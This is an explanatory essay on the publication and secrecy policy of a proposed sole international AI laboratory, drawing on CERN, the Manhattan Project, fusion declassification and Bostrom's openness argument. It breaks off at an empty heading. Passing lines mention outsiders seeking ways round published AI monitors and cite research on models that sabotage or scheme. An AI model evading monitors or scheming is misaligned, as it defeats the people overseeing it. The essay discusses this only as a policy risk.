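# Open publication or secrecy for the research of a single international AI laboratory

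## What would a sole international AI laboratory have to publish or withhold?

A sole international AI laboratory is a proposed research institution, run jointly by several states, that alone would be allowed to develop artificial intelligence (AI) above an agreed level. Companies, universities and national governments would have to stay below it. The idea comes from researchers who fear that competition pushes developers to build powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them, and who think a shared monopoly would relieve that pressure.

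A laboratory with a monopoly on building the most advanced AI would also have a near-monopoly on knowledge about it. Its member states, the countries that join its founding treaty and share in governing it, would have to decide which findings it publishes, which it shares only with them and which it keeps secret. People debating this tend to cite two twentieth-century models: CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which publishes its results, and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

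An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which a computer processes huge amounts of data and adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less training compute. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or cheaper to build. Safety research is work on making them behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Interpretability, usually counted as safety research, is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Proliferation is the spread of the ability to build dangerous AI to people or states outside the agreement,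 which is mainly what advocates of secrecy want to prevent.

### Two designs for a monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty under which a single institution would develop advanced AI and the signatories would enforce a ban on anyone else doing so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition but roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The ban would limit the computation used in a training run, with a suggested ceiling of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments would require cloud-computing companies, whose data centres most developers rent, to refuse any larger run. They would later track specialised chips as well, which inspectors can find more easily than data or ideas. Because algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same amount of computation, Hausenloy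 and colleagues accepted that the ceiling would have to fall over time.

MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and only then slowly build more capable ones. Its working conditions would resemble those of a nuclear weapons site. Sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks, accept monitoring of their lives outside work, and sign non-disclosure agreements that could carry prison sentences if broken. After leaving, they could not join a similar project. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted many countries to join the ban but only a few people to do the most advanced research. They expected states to join even without access to that research, for the economic benefits and a safer world.

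A more recent design is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and suggests nine founders. Five already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

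Voting power would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that keep to the rules without joining would share 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to later members and to companies, though companies would get no vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

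Forethought's project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development. If the technology allows, it would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that no single government could take a working copy. Members would need the project's approval to train anything above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's ceiling, probably because training runs had grown so much between the two proposals. This monopoly would also be a little looser than MAGIC's, since a member could in principle get permission for its own large run under supervision. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and says many of the specifics are likely to be wrong.

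### Why most plans for a "CERN for AI" raise a different question

The label "CERN for AI" is better known than either of these designs, but it usually refers to a laboratory that would operate alongside many others. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes an institution costing €30–35 billion over its first three years, which would build trustworthy AI and help Europe catch up with American companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies pool their computers and researchers so that they depend less on the United States and China. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that those two powers jointly back the world's best laboratory, which need not be the only one. The version that Chatham House examined would probably not control the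 most capable systems. It would study the safety of models that companies own, and would rely on those companies for access.

There are exceptions. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a facility that would centralise the training of frontier models, the most capable of their day, with a separate inspectorate to oversee it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, sketches a protocol that would confine the riskiest development to a joint international laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an intermediate arrangement, in which an American-led alliance gets priority access to the best chips and the number of frontier projects falls from perhaps four to perhaps one without a formal ban on private developers.

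A sole laboratory that withholds a result about the most advanced systems keeps it from everybody, because nobody else may lawfully build the systems needed to rediscover it. When there are several laboratories, a company in California may find and publish a year later what a European laboratory withheld. A sole laboratory also has no lawful competitors, so its concern about publishing is that it might help people who would break the agreement.

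As of early December 2026 no government had publicly announced negotiations on a sole laboratory. The most visible diplomatic effort, led by Britain, is much more modest. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants a deal, to be called the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, reporting of incidents and independent safety checks. Developers would disclose more about risks but would carry on competing. Even this may be hard to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations,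 Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

### What the laboratory would produce

A sole laboratory would turn out several kinds of knowledge, and outsiders could do very different things with each.

| Output | What it consists of | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model, alter it, remove its safeguards |
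| Code | Programs that prepare data and train, test or run models | Repeat or adapt the work, given enough chips |
| Training methods | Choices of data, model design and training procedure | Reach the same ability with less training compute |
| Test results | Measurements of what a model can do, dangerous tasks included | Judge the risk, and learn which abilities are within reach |
| Safety methods | Ways to shape a model's behaviour, and monitors that catch misbehaviour | Protect other systems, or look for ways round the monitors |
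| Interpretability findings | Evidence about the processes inside a model | Check the laboratory's explanations, and sometimes design better models |
| Incident reports | Accounts of accidents, thefts, misuse and unexpected behaviour | Avoid the same failure, or copy the attack |
| Scientific discoveries made with AI | New medicines, materials, proofs and so on | Use them directly, for good or ill |

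Most of what the laboratory would have to publish or withhold can both help and harm. A dual-use finding is a result that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For instance, a new way to design proteins might yield both a vaccine and a toxin. Safety research raises a similar problem when it has a capability side effect, meaning that it also increases what AI can do.

Hausenloy and colleagues concluded that MAGIC should vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with other researchers, even those from signatory countries. In their example, MAGIC tries to build systems that rely less on large models, because engineers cannot read the inner workings of such models. It also looks for ways to get the same ability out of a smaller model. If it published a method that worked, someone else could apply it to the largest model available and get a far more capable system.

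### The choices for each output

Immediate publication means that anyone can read or download the output as soon as it is ready. Under a delay, or embargo, the laboratory publishes the same material later, on a fixed date or once a condition is met, such as the repair of a security flaw. Redaction means publishing at once with parts removed. For example, a paper might report that a model can help to design a pathogen but omit the prompts that produced that help. With members-only release, the laboratory shares a finding with member states' authorised staff but not with the public. Classification legally restricts information to authorised people, with penalties for disclosure, and a fully classified finding might reach only a few people inside the laboratory.

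A laboratory has further options with models, because people can use a model without possessing it. CFG set out three steps for its European laboratory. The laboratory would at first publish the weights of its models for anyone to download. Once models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to qualified firms. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers send requests to them on its own computers. At each later step, outsiders are less able to alter the model and the laboratory is more able to cut them off.

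The laboratory would make these choices separately for each output, and could combine them for a single one. For a new monitoring technique, it might publish a summary immediately, give member states the full paper, and keep the code inside the laboratory. It could withhold a model's weights and still publish every test the model failed. Some companies do the reverse. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all let people download the weights of their main models, yet they averaged only 30 points out of 100 in a recent comparison of how much developers disclose, so calling them "open" describes only how they handle weights.

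### What AI companies publish and withhold now

That comparison comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored thirteen developers on what they reveal about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall is due to changes in the 2025 edition, which used different criteria and added new companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* includes the same warning alongside its figures for individual companies, which show Meta dropping from 60 to 31. But some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half of MAGIC's proposed ceiling) but not in 2025.

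Companies reveal least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. They more readily publish tests of a model's abilities and risks, but often describe the method in too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test material. Readers need this information because a model may score well on questions whose answers it has already seen.

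Much of this testing appears in system cards, documents in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks and the tests it ran. Companies largely decide when to publish them. Google published the safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks after releasing the model, as Fortune reported in 2025, so early users could not read about the risks in the report first.

Research papers have also become harder to publish, at least at Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes press reporting on a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often have to convince several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and most of today's language models,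 including competitors', build on it. Some papers never appear, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' complaints that the company held back work showing its own models performing worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

All three accounts rely on one Financial Times investigation and mostly anonymous staff, so they show the direction of the policy better than its extent. DeepMind still publishes, and the papers it lists for May 2026 include one on testing whether AI models tend to sabotage work and another on whether they scheme. A company can evidently guard its capability research and still publish at least some of its safety research.

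Companies may next hold back the models themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected developers increasingly to reserve models that are good at coding or AI research for internal use. The result is weaker when the answers are sorted more strictly. Of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly, half expected internal use only and a fifth expected public release. The sample may also lean towards people with strong views, since only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted.

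The interviewees' reasons are more useful here than the count because they show where the comparison with a sole laboratory fails. Twelve interviewees said that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company may prefer to use for its own research. Six mentioned security or the danger that others would copy the model's abilities. But ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release.

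A sole laboratory would have no lawful competitors, which removes the most common reason for withholding work. It also mostly removes the most common reason for releasing it, unless the laboratory sells shares, as Forethought's would. Scarce computing power, fear of misuse and fear of embarrassment would remain as reasons to withhold. A laboratory that answers to a dozen governments would have reason to hide a test that makes it look bad, and there would be no competitor to publish the same test.

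### What the proposals leave unsaid

Neither monopoly design contains a publication policy. Hausenloy and colleagues require vetting but do not say who would do it, by what standard or by what deadline. They also imagine researchers outside MAGIC working on basic safety problems such as interpretability, but do not explain what those researchers would learn from the models inside it. They concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down. They are clearest about scientific discoveries, which MAGIC would check for danger and then give to all its members, since sharing information with one more country costs almost nothing.

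Forethought wrote detailed rules for releasing weights and deploying models, but none for releasing papers, test results or incident reports. Under its draft treaty, any decision not listed as major is made by simple majority. Read literally, this would let the United States alone decide which of the project's findings the other members' scientists, or the public, can see. Forethought gives no sign of having intended this, and a treaty drafter could fix it with one line. How member states should divide that power is a larger question, which other drafts address more fully.

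Forethought's treaty makes the project the owner of all the intellectual property it creates, but that leaves largely open how much the project keeps secret. An owner can patent an invention, which requires describing it publicly, or protect it as a trade secret, which lasts only as long as the owner doesn't disclose it. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets because they do not want to reveal crucial technical information. The paper's proposed partnership would regularly share research findings among its members, and its founders could choose whether to license its models, deploy them centrally or release them openly.

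*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines secrecy more closely. It looks to biological laboratories of the highest containment level for working rules and considers how to stop sensitive research details from leaking. CFG went furthest toward openness. Its European laboratory would treat secrecy as an exception that needs a security reason, and a team that hid information without one could lose its programme. Management would assign each programme to a lower or an upper security tier after a three-month trial, before anyone knows what the programme will find. CFG could accept such a rough sorting because other laboratories would go on working in the same field and could publish much of what its upper tier withheld.

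## How did CERN and the Manhattan Project treat their findings?

CERN's founders wrote a publication policy into their treaty, which neither of the monopoly designs for AI does. European governments agreed the text in Paris in July 1953 (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, 1960). One sentence of Article II states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules support each other, since a laboratory that did military work could hardly publish all of it. The amended treaty, on CERN's web page of the same title, keeps the sentence unchanged.

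CERN's rule that its results must be made public is hard to remove. The council decides most scientific and technical questions by simple majority, with one vote per country, but changing the rule would take an amendment, which every member state must accept in writing. A majority therefore cannot impose secrecy on the laboratory, whereas Forethought's draft might let the United States do so alone.

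### What CERN's openness covers

CERN's duty to publish has no deadline. It covers research results, but it is less clear whether it covers engineering drawings, computer programs or raw data. The duty binds only CERN itself. Member states must help scientists and information move between countries, but a state may withhold information if it believes sharing it would harm its security. A government can therefore read everything CERN finds while keeping its own nuclear research secret.

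That exception probably made it easier for Britain to join, because Britain had tested an atomic bomb nine months before the signing. West Germany, another founder, was still under Allied occupation. If the new laboratory had done secret work, its founders would have had to decide which of them could see it, only eight years after some of them had been at war with each other. They avoided the question by making the laboratory civilian and its results public. They also worked together because large accelerators were becoming too expensive for most European countries to build alone. The Convention limited each member's share of the basic programme's cost to a quarter.

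CERN's choice of subject mattered at least as much to its openness as the politics did. CERN studies high-energy physics, in which researchers collide subatomic particles to learn what matter consists of. The founders confined it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and listed what it could do, starting with two particle accelerators and work on cosmic rays. Two thirds of all members had to approve any further programme. Despite the word "nuclear" in its name, CERN had no mandate to develop reactors or enrich uranium. The founders could promise to publish everything because they had chosen a field in which few findings would help anyone build a weapon. A sole AI laboratory could not choose its subject this way, since governments would create it to handle the most dangerous part of the field.

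*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, the Soviet bloc's counterpart to CERN, declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". Unlike CERN's clause, which restricts the work its staff may do and which its council can check, Dubna's rule restricts what readers do with the results, and the institute has little means of enforcing it once a paper is out. An AI laboratory that released model weights under a licence banning harmful use would have the same difficulty.

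CERN has since gone well beyond the treaty. It requires its authors to make all their peer-reviewed primary research articles free to read, by default under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. In 2022 it adopted a broader policy that also covers data, software and hardware. Dinmore, in *CERN publishes comprehensive open science policy*, says the aim is to make all CERN's research accessible to wider society as well as to other researchers. CERN (2025) announced the first progress report on the policy in October, covering 2023 and 2024.

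CERN releases data from the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest accelerator, in stages. Its policy provides for data to come out "at different levels of abstraction and at different points in time", so outsiders may get simplified data or have to wait for it. The stated purpose is to get the most science out of the data, and the policy summary does not mention danger. A sole AI laboratory could copy CERN's staged releases, but it would need its own reasons for each delay.

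### Secrecy around and inside Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, compartmentalised the work so that each worker learned only what the task required. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Only Groves knew the whole project. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes these controls as unprecedented in the United States, partly because they applied to so many employees of private companies and universities.

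Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception because its staff could share information more openly with one another. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Groves first planned to put the laboratory's scientists in uniform, but dropped the plan because of objections from many of the people its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted to recruit. Oppenheimer argued for free communication inside the laboratory and accepted that this meant strict controls on anything leaving it. By June 1943 staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Nobody regulated conversation, though everyone was supposed to think before speaking.

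Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium at which scientists discussed technical problems across the laboratory. Groves complained that they talked too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale. He also argued that such exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. The two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

Compartmentalisation did more damage between Los Alamos and the project's other sites. Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the Chicago reactor laboratory and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy's historians call this information "vital to Los Alamos". Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 over the policy. He told Oppenheimer that it meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back", according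 to the Los Alamos history *Here's your damned organization chart*. Nobody can say how much sooner the bomb would have been ready without these rules, since there was no second project for comparison, but the people who complained about them wanted the project to succeed.

Residents of Los Alamos lived under severe controls. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and security officers listened to some long-distance calls. Until late 1944 residents could leave the area only in an emergency. Prominent scientists travelled under false names. Even so, night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that staff had forgotten to lock away, and two scientists passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

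Groves also wanted scientists to spend all their time on the bomb and ignore interesting questions that did not bear on it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They could accept that for the length of a war, but a sole AI laboratory might impose similar rules for a whole career. It would also face some safety problems that nobody yet knows how to state precisely.

Oppenheimer's arrangement comes close to members-only release. MAGIC would be stricter with its researchers than Oppenheimer was with his, because it would separate them into compartments. Hausenloy and colleagues may have good reason for this, since Los Alamos had a small British mission, while a sole laboratory might employ citizens of a dozen or more states, each with an intelligence service. A spy could also copy an entire AI model as a file, while a spy in 1945 had to carry or memorise what he stole.

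### What the Smyth Report could reveal

The Manhattan Project, which some people cite as a model of secrecy, also published a general account of its work in 1945. In March 1944, more than a year before the first test, officials asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it. The War Department released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The head of Britain's scientific group in America had agreed to the release on Britain's behalf, and President Truman gave the final approval.

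In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled in 1962 that two groups had wanted the report for opposite reasons. Some officials wanted to show the public how much atomic bombs would change world politics. Those in charge of secrecy thought too many people knew too much for complete silence to last, so they wanted an official account to limit what anyone else could say. Both purposes appear in the report's opening pages, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*. Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely "only if they are informed", and Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

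Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what could go in. As Quist sets them out, they asked three things about each piece of information:

- Was it important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists?
- Did competent scientists generally know it already, or could they work it out from what was known and from the fact that the project had succeeded?
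- Did it have no real bearing on producing bombs, or could a group of 15 people, no more than five of them senior, discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory?

Quist says information had to pass all three tests. But the rule he quotes puts "or" between the last two, so a relevant fact may have needed to pass only one of those two. Only this looser reading would have let Smyth print a fact that nobody outside the project had guessed but that a small team could find in a few months. A treaty for an AI laboratory would need more careful drafting.

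Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, used Smyth's letters to trace the large cuts made to the report. Smyth had first meant to write without regard to secrecy and cut the draft later. Groves and his advisers removed the work on the bomb's design, including implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium core. They also removed the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, but kept the basic nuclear physics. Groves's reason for cutting the metallurgy was that an ordinary scientist could not do such work without materials that were unavailable. The results would have been especially useful to a foreign government that did obtain plutonium, because rediscovering them would have been slow and expensive.

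Groves also asked Smyth to name more people in the report, because he feared that scientists without public credit would later claim it and give away secrets. The report's omissions distorted the history. Hanford, the site that produced the plutonium, used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs, and chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. Even if everything left in the report was accurate, a reader would think that physicists had done most of the work. An AI laboratory that published redacted papers could mislead in the same way, for instance by reporting how well its monitors work but leaving out the methods that defeat them.

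Smyth thought the report did little to help other countries build bombs. By 1940 scientists everywhere knew the basic principles, and the main unknown was whether a bomb would work, which Hiroshima settled. After that, he argued, any large industrial country could make one eventually, and secrecy could affect only the timing. He did not think a delay of even a year or two would have mattered much. He also credited the report with making possible an open debate about who should control atomic energy, which ended with a civilian commission in charge. Smyth was defending his own work, however. His best example was that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States had released no official information on it, but this does not show whether the report sped up the earlier Soviet atomic bomb.

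His point about timing applies less well to AI. If a sole laboratory were set up to give safety research more time, a delay of a year or two might be most of the benefit of secrecy.

After the war, Groves asked Tolman and six other scientists, including Oppenheimer, to decide what else to release. They did not believe that hiding scientific information could strengthen the United States in the long term. They wrote that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years on. But release was slow. The Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* records that reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant.

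Officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Quist reports that in 1947 and 1948, programme officials at the new Atomic Energy Commission told its classification staff not to release documents about radiation experiments on human beings, partly because of public relations and the risk of lawsuits. Embarrassment was not among the Tolman committee's criteria for secrecy, which concerned military security, patents and America's position in international discussions.

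### Why governments opened fusion research

Fusion research began in secret and was almost entirely public within eight years. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. To use it in a power station, physicists have to heat a gas to many millions of degrees, which turns it into a plasma, and keep the plasma away from the walls of its container, usually with magnetic fields.

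*On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) traces the first Soviet plans for controlled fusion to the wish for more bomb material. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that one large fusion reactor could make up to 100 grams a day of tritium, an ingredient of such bombs. Secrecy was so strict that even top-secret reports called plasma "goo" and temperature "altitude". One prominent theorist lost his job because he knew somebody who had emigrated.

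Secrecy did not prevent a race, and may have made those in it more nervous. In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a physicist working in a secret island laboratory had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but Soviet and American officials both took it as a reason to start fusion programmes. Stalin signed the Soviet order within six weeks. A sole AI laboratory could face similar rumours about illegal projects, and its own secrecy could start rumours about its work.

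By the mid-1950s, Soviet fusion experiments had stalled at a few hundred thousand degrees. Igor Kurchatov, head of the Soviet nuclear programme, decided that fusion research needed to be declassified. He told his government that the research had a peaceful purpose and would gain from international cooperation. In April 1956 he travelled to Britain with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and lectured on the Soviet experiments to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre.

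According to ITER's *60 years ago*, the lecture's audience learned mainly that Soviet physicists had been working along much the same lines as the British and Americans. Some Western officials, especially in Washington, suspected a trick to make naive scientists give away secrets. In May a British minister told Parliament that the lecture did not call for any "special acceleration" of Britain's own releases (Hansard, 1956).

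Officials were already considering release in private. On the day of one April meeting, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) noted that John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, favoured releasing the existing fusion data but thought that some future data might have to be secret. His Canadian counterpart wanted to release everything. Cockcroft's reservation makes this history less reassuring as a precedent for openness, because he was willing to publish fusion research while the technology did not yet work but wanted the option of secrecy if that changed.

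The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1228* (1956) record the American debate. In September 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to propose that Britain and the United States release basic fusion science and keep critical reactor technology secret. Harold Vance explained that the purpose was to bring in more scientists and so improve the chance of a major discovery. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, voted against the proposal. He asked whether the Smyth Report's account of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, had improved the American process. Willard Libby believed it had. Strauss answered that the Russians had probably based their own process on the account, so he was not certain that releasing it had been desirable. Both could have been right, but the minutes contain no evidence for either claim. A publication board at an AI laboratory would often have to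 decide with as little evidence.

Britain and the United States announced the end of secrecy in their magnetic fusion programmes days before a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* quotes Richard Post, an American fusion physicist, as saying that by then people recognised the problem "would be long and difficult" and that everyone would benefit from sharing information. The Soviet Union also opened its work. About 5,000 scientists attended the conference, which heard or received more than 100 papers on fusion, according to an anniversary history from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008). The rivals found that they had independently developed similar ideas and instruments. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, thought the open discussion was more important than any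 single result.

Openness brought in newcomers, as Vance had hoped. Eduard Hintz, a young German physicist, drove to Geneva with three colleagues. His group went home with new ideas and presented its own experimental results at the next big conference. Openness also helped settle disputes. In 1968 a Soviet team reported a temperature of about ten million degrees in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic device, and some foreign physicists did not believe it. Artsimovich invited a British team to bring its own five tons of laser equipment and measure the plasma. The British measurements confirmed the result in 1969, and laboratories in several countries then turned to tokamaks. ITER, the experimental reactor that Russia, the United States, China and other partners are building in southern France, is a tokamak.

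Openness did not make fusion easy. In 1961 Artsimovich told colleagues that they did not know how long they would have to stay in Purgatory, and work on ITER started half a century after the Geneva conference. Governments also did not open everything. Classification rules for laser fusion, which is closer to weapons physics, were still under review in 1974.

Governments ended the secrecy when the work had stalled, its military value looked remote, and their rivals turned out to know much the same things. AI capability research meets few of these conditions, since its methods work and a developer can use an improvement at once. Safety research fits better because much of it is unsolved, more people working on it would help, and a country gains when its rivals' systems behave as intended. This is a good argument for sharing safety findings, at least those that wouldn't also do much to advance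 capabilities.

### How AI compares, feature by feature

| Feature | CERN | Manhattan Project | Fusion research, 1951–58 | AI in a sole laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Little | The whole purpose | Expected at first, later remote | Large, alongside wide civilian use |
| Cost of copying a result | Repeating an experiment needs an accelerator | Principles were cheap to learn, bombs needed a vast industry | Machines were costly and did not yet work | Weights are cheap to copy, methods need chips |
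| Need for rare materials | Little | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Little, since the main fuel comes from water | Advanced chips |
| Rivals | Other physics laboratories, which also publish | Germany, then the Soviet Union | Three national programmes | No lawful ones, perhaps some hidden ones |
| Owner | Member states | The United States, with British and Canadian help | Each government separately | Member states, perhaps using hired companies |

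AI research is closer to the Manhattan Project's work than to CERN's in its military usefulness, but it is harder to divide into parts to publish and parts to keep secret. Groves could leave nuclear physics in the Smyth Report and take bomb design out because different people did the two kinds of work and wrote them up separately. In AI, a single training method may improve a medical assistant and a system for attacking computer networks equally, so a censor would have no obvious part to remove.

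How hard it is to copy a laboratory's work depends on what leaks, and none of the older cases is a good guide for model weights. A foreign government that read every secret paper from Los Alamos would still have needed reactors or enrichment plants, and Smyth stressed the "enormous engineering and industrial effort" involved. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Training methods are more like nuclear findings, since a thief still needs chips to use them. The test of 15 people working for a year could be adapted to such methods if it also specified how much computing power the group had. It would also need frequent revision because AI models now do part of the research, so a small group can do more each year.

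Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium because they are hard to make and few companies can produce them. This similarity is the strongest support the Manhattan comparison gives to advocates of a sole laboratory. If member states controlled the chips, they could more safely publish research, as Groves could publish physics while uranium and plutonium stayed scarce. But companies have already sold large numbers of chips for ordinary business. The number a developer needs also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium required for a chain reaction under given conditions. Some of the laboratory's own papers would reduce the number of chips needed further.

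AI today looks rather like fusion research before 1958, with several developers working along similar lines and withholding results from one another. Creating a sole laboratory would change this. CERN's staff can learn how far competing physicists have got by reading their publications, but the sole laboratory would know roughly as much about its hidden rivals' progress as Groves knew about Germany's. It would have to guess whether those rivals already had a finding, which was a criterion in Smyth and Tolman's rules.

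A single AI laboratory would most resemble CERN in its ownership, since both belong to many states. It might also hire companies, as Groves did, and they would bring commercial secrets. Before releasing a document, Manhattan Project reviewers had to check that it would not harm the government's patent position, and Tolman's committee consulted 12 of the corporations involved. CERN's founders avoided most such conflicts by choosing a subject with few military or commercial secrets to protect. The member states of an AI laboratory would have to write rules for handling these conflicts.

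## What harm could published capability research do if nobody else may build advanced AI?

The best-known argument against publishing capability research is about competition among AI developers, but a sole laboratory would have no lawful competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about a world with many developers in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017). By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas as the research produces them. He favoured it in the short term, because letting more people use an existing technique costs almost nothing, but he worried about the last stage before somebody builds AI that surpasses people.

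### Why publication tightens a race

Bostrom argued that if all developers can read the same algorithms, they differ mainly in how much computing power and data they have. More of them will then be close to the lead, and the leader will have less room to take safety measures without being overtaken. Suppose the leader's engineers can build a vital control mechanism only once the rest of the system works, and need six months to do it. In a close race, they would lose the lead to a team willing to skip that work. They could also lose it by adding a safety measure that made the system run a hundred times slower. With more teams near the lead, it is also more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

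Bostrom also expected openness to speed up AI development, which would leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness would mostly speed up capability research. He thought this mattered less than the effect on competition.

Most of this argument fails if the monopoly works. With no lawful rival to overtake it, the laboratory could stop for six months or run a slow but safe system, and publishing a method would not force it to move faster. Some commercial considerations would also disappear. Bostrom noted that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, but the laboratory's staff could not lawfully do the same work elsewhere. He also noted that companies may invest less in research if competitors can copy it for free, but member states could fund the laboratory through taxes.

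Publication would still narrow the gap between the laboratory and its followers, which would now be governments outside the treaty and hidden projects in member countries. These followers would probably be less cautious than ordinary companies, since they would be ignoring or breaking an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe. If one of them came within six months of the laboratory, the laboratory would again be in the kind of race Bostrom describes.

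A mathematical model in Bostrom's paper illustrates how much publication could help a hidden project. It assumes that building advanced AI takes several key ideas, and that a team has the same probability of finding each one within a given time, independently of the others. If there were five ideas and a hidden team had an even chance of finding each, it would find them all about 3 per cent of the time. If the laboratory published four of the five, the team's chance would rise to 50 per cent. Bostrom used the model to explain why closed research favours large groups, and called it too simple to be realistic. It also leaves out computing power, which the treaty would limit.

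### How a published method weakens a limit on computing

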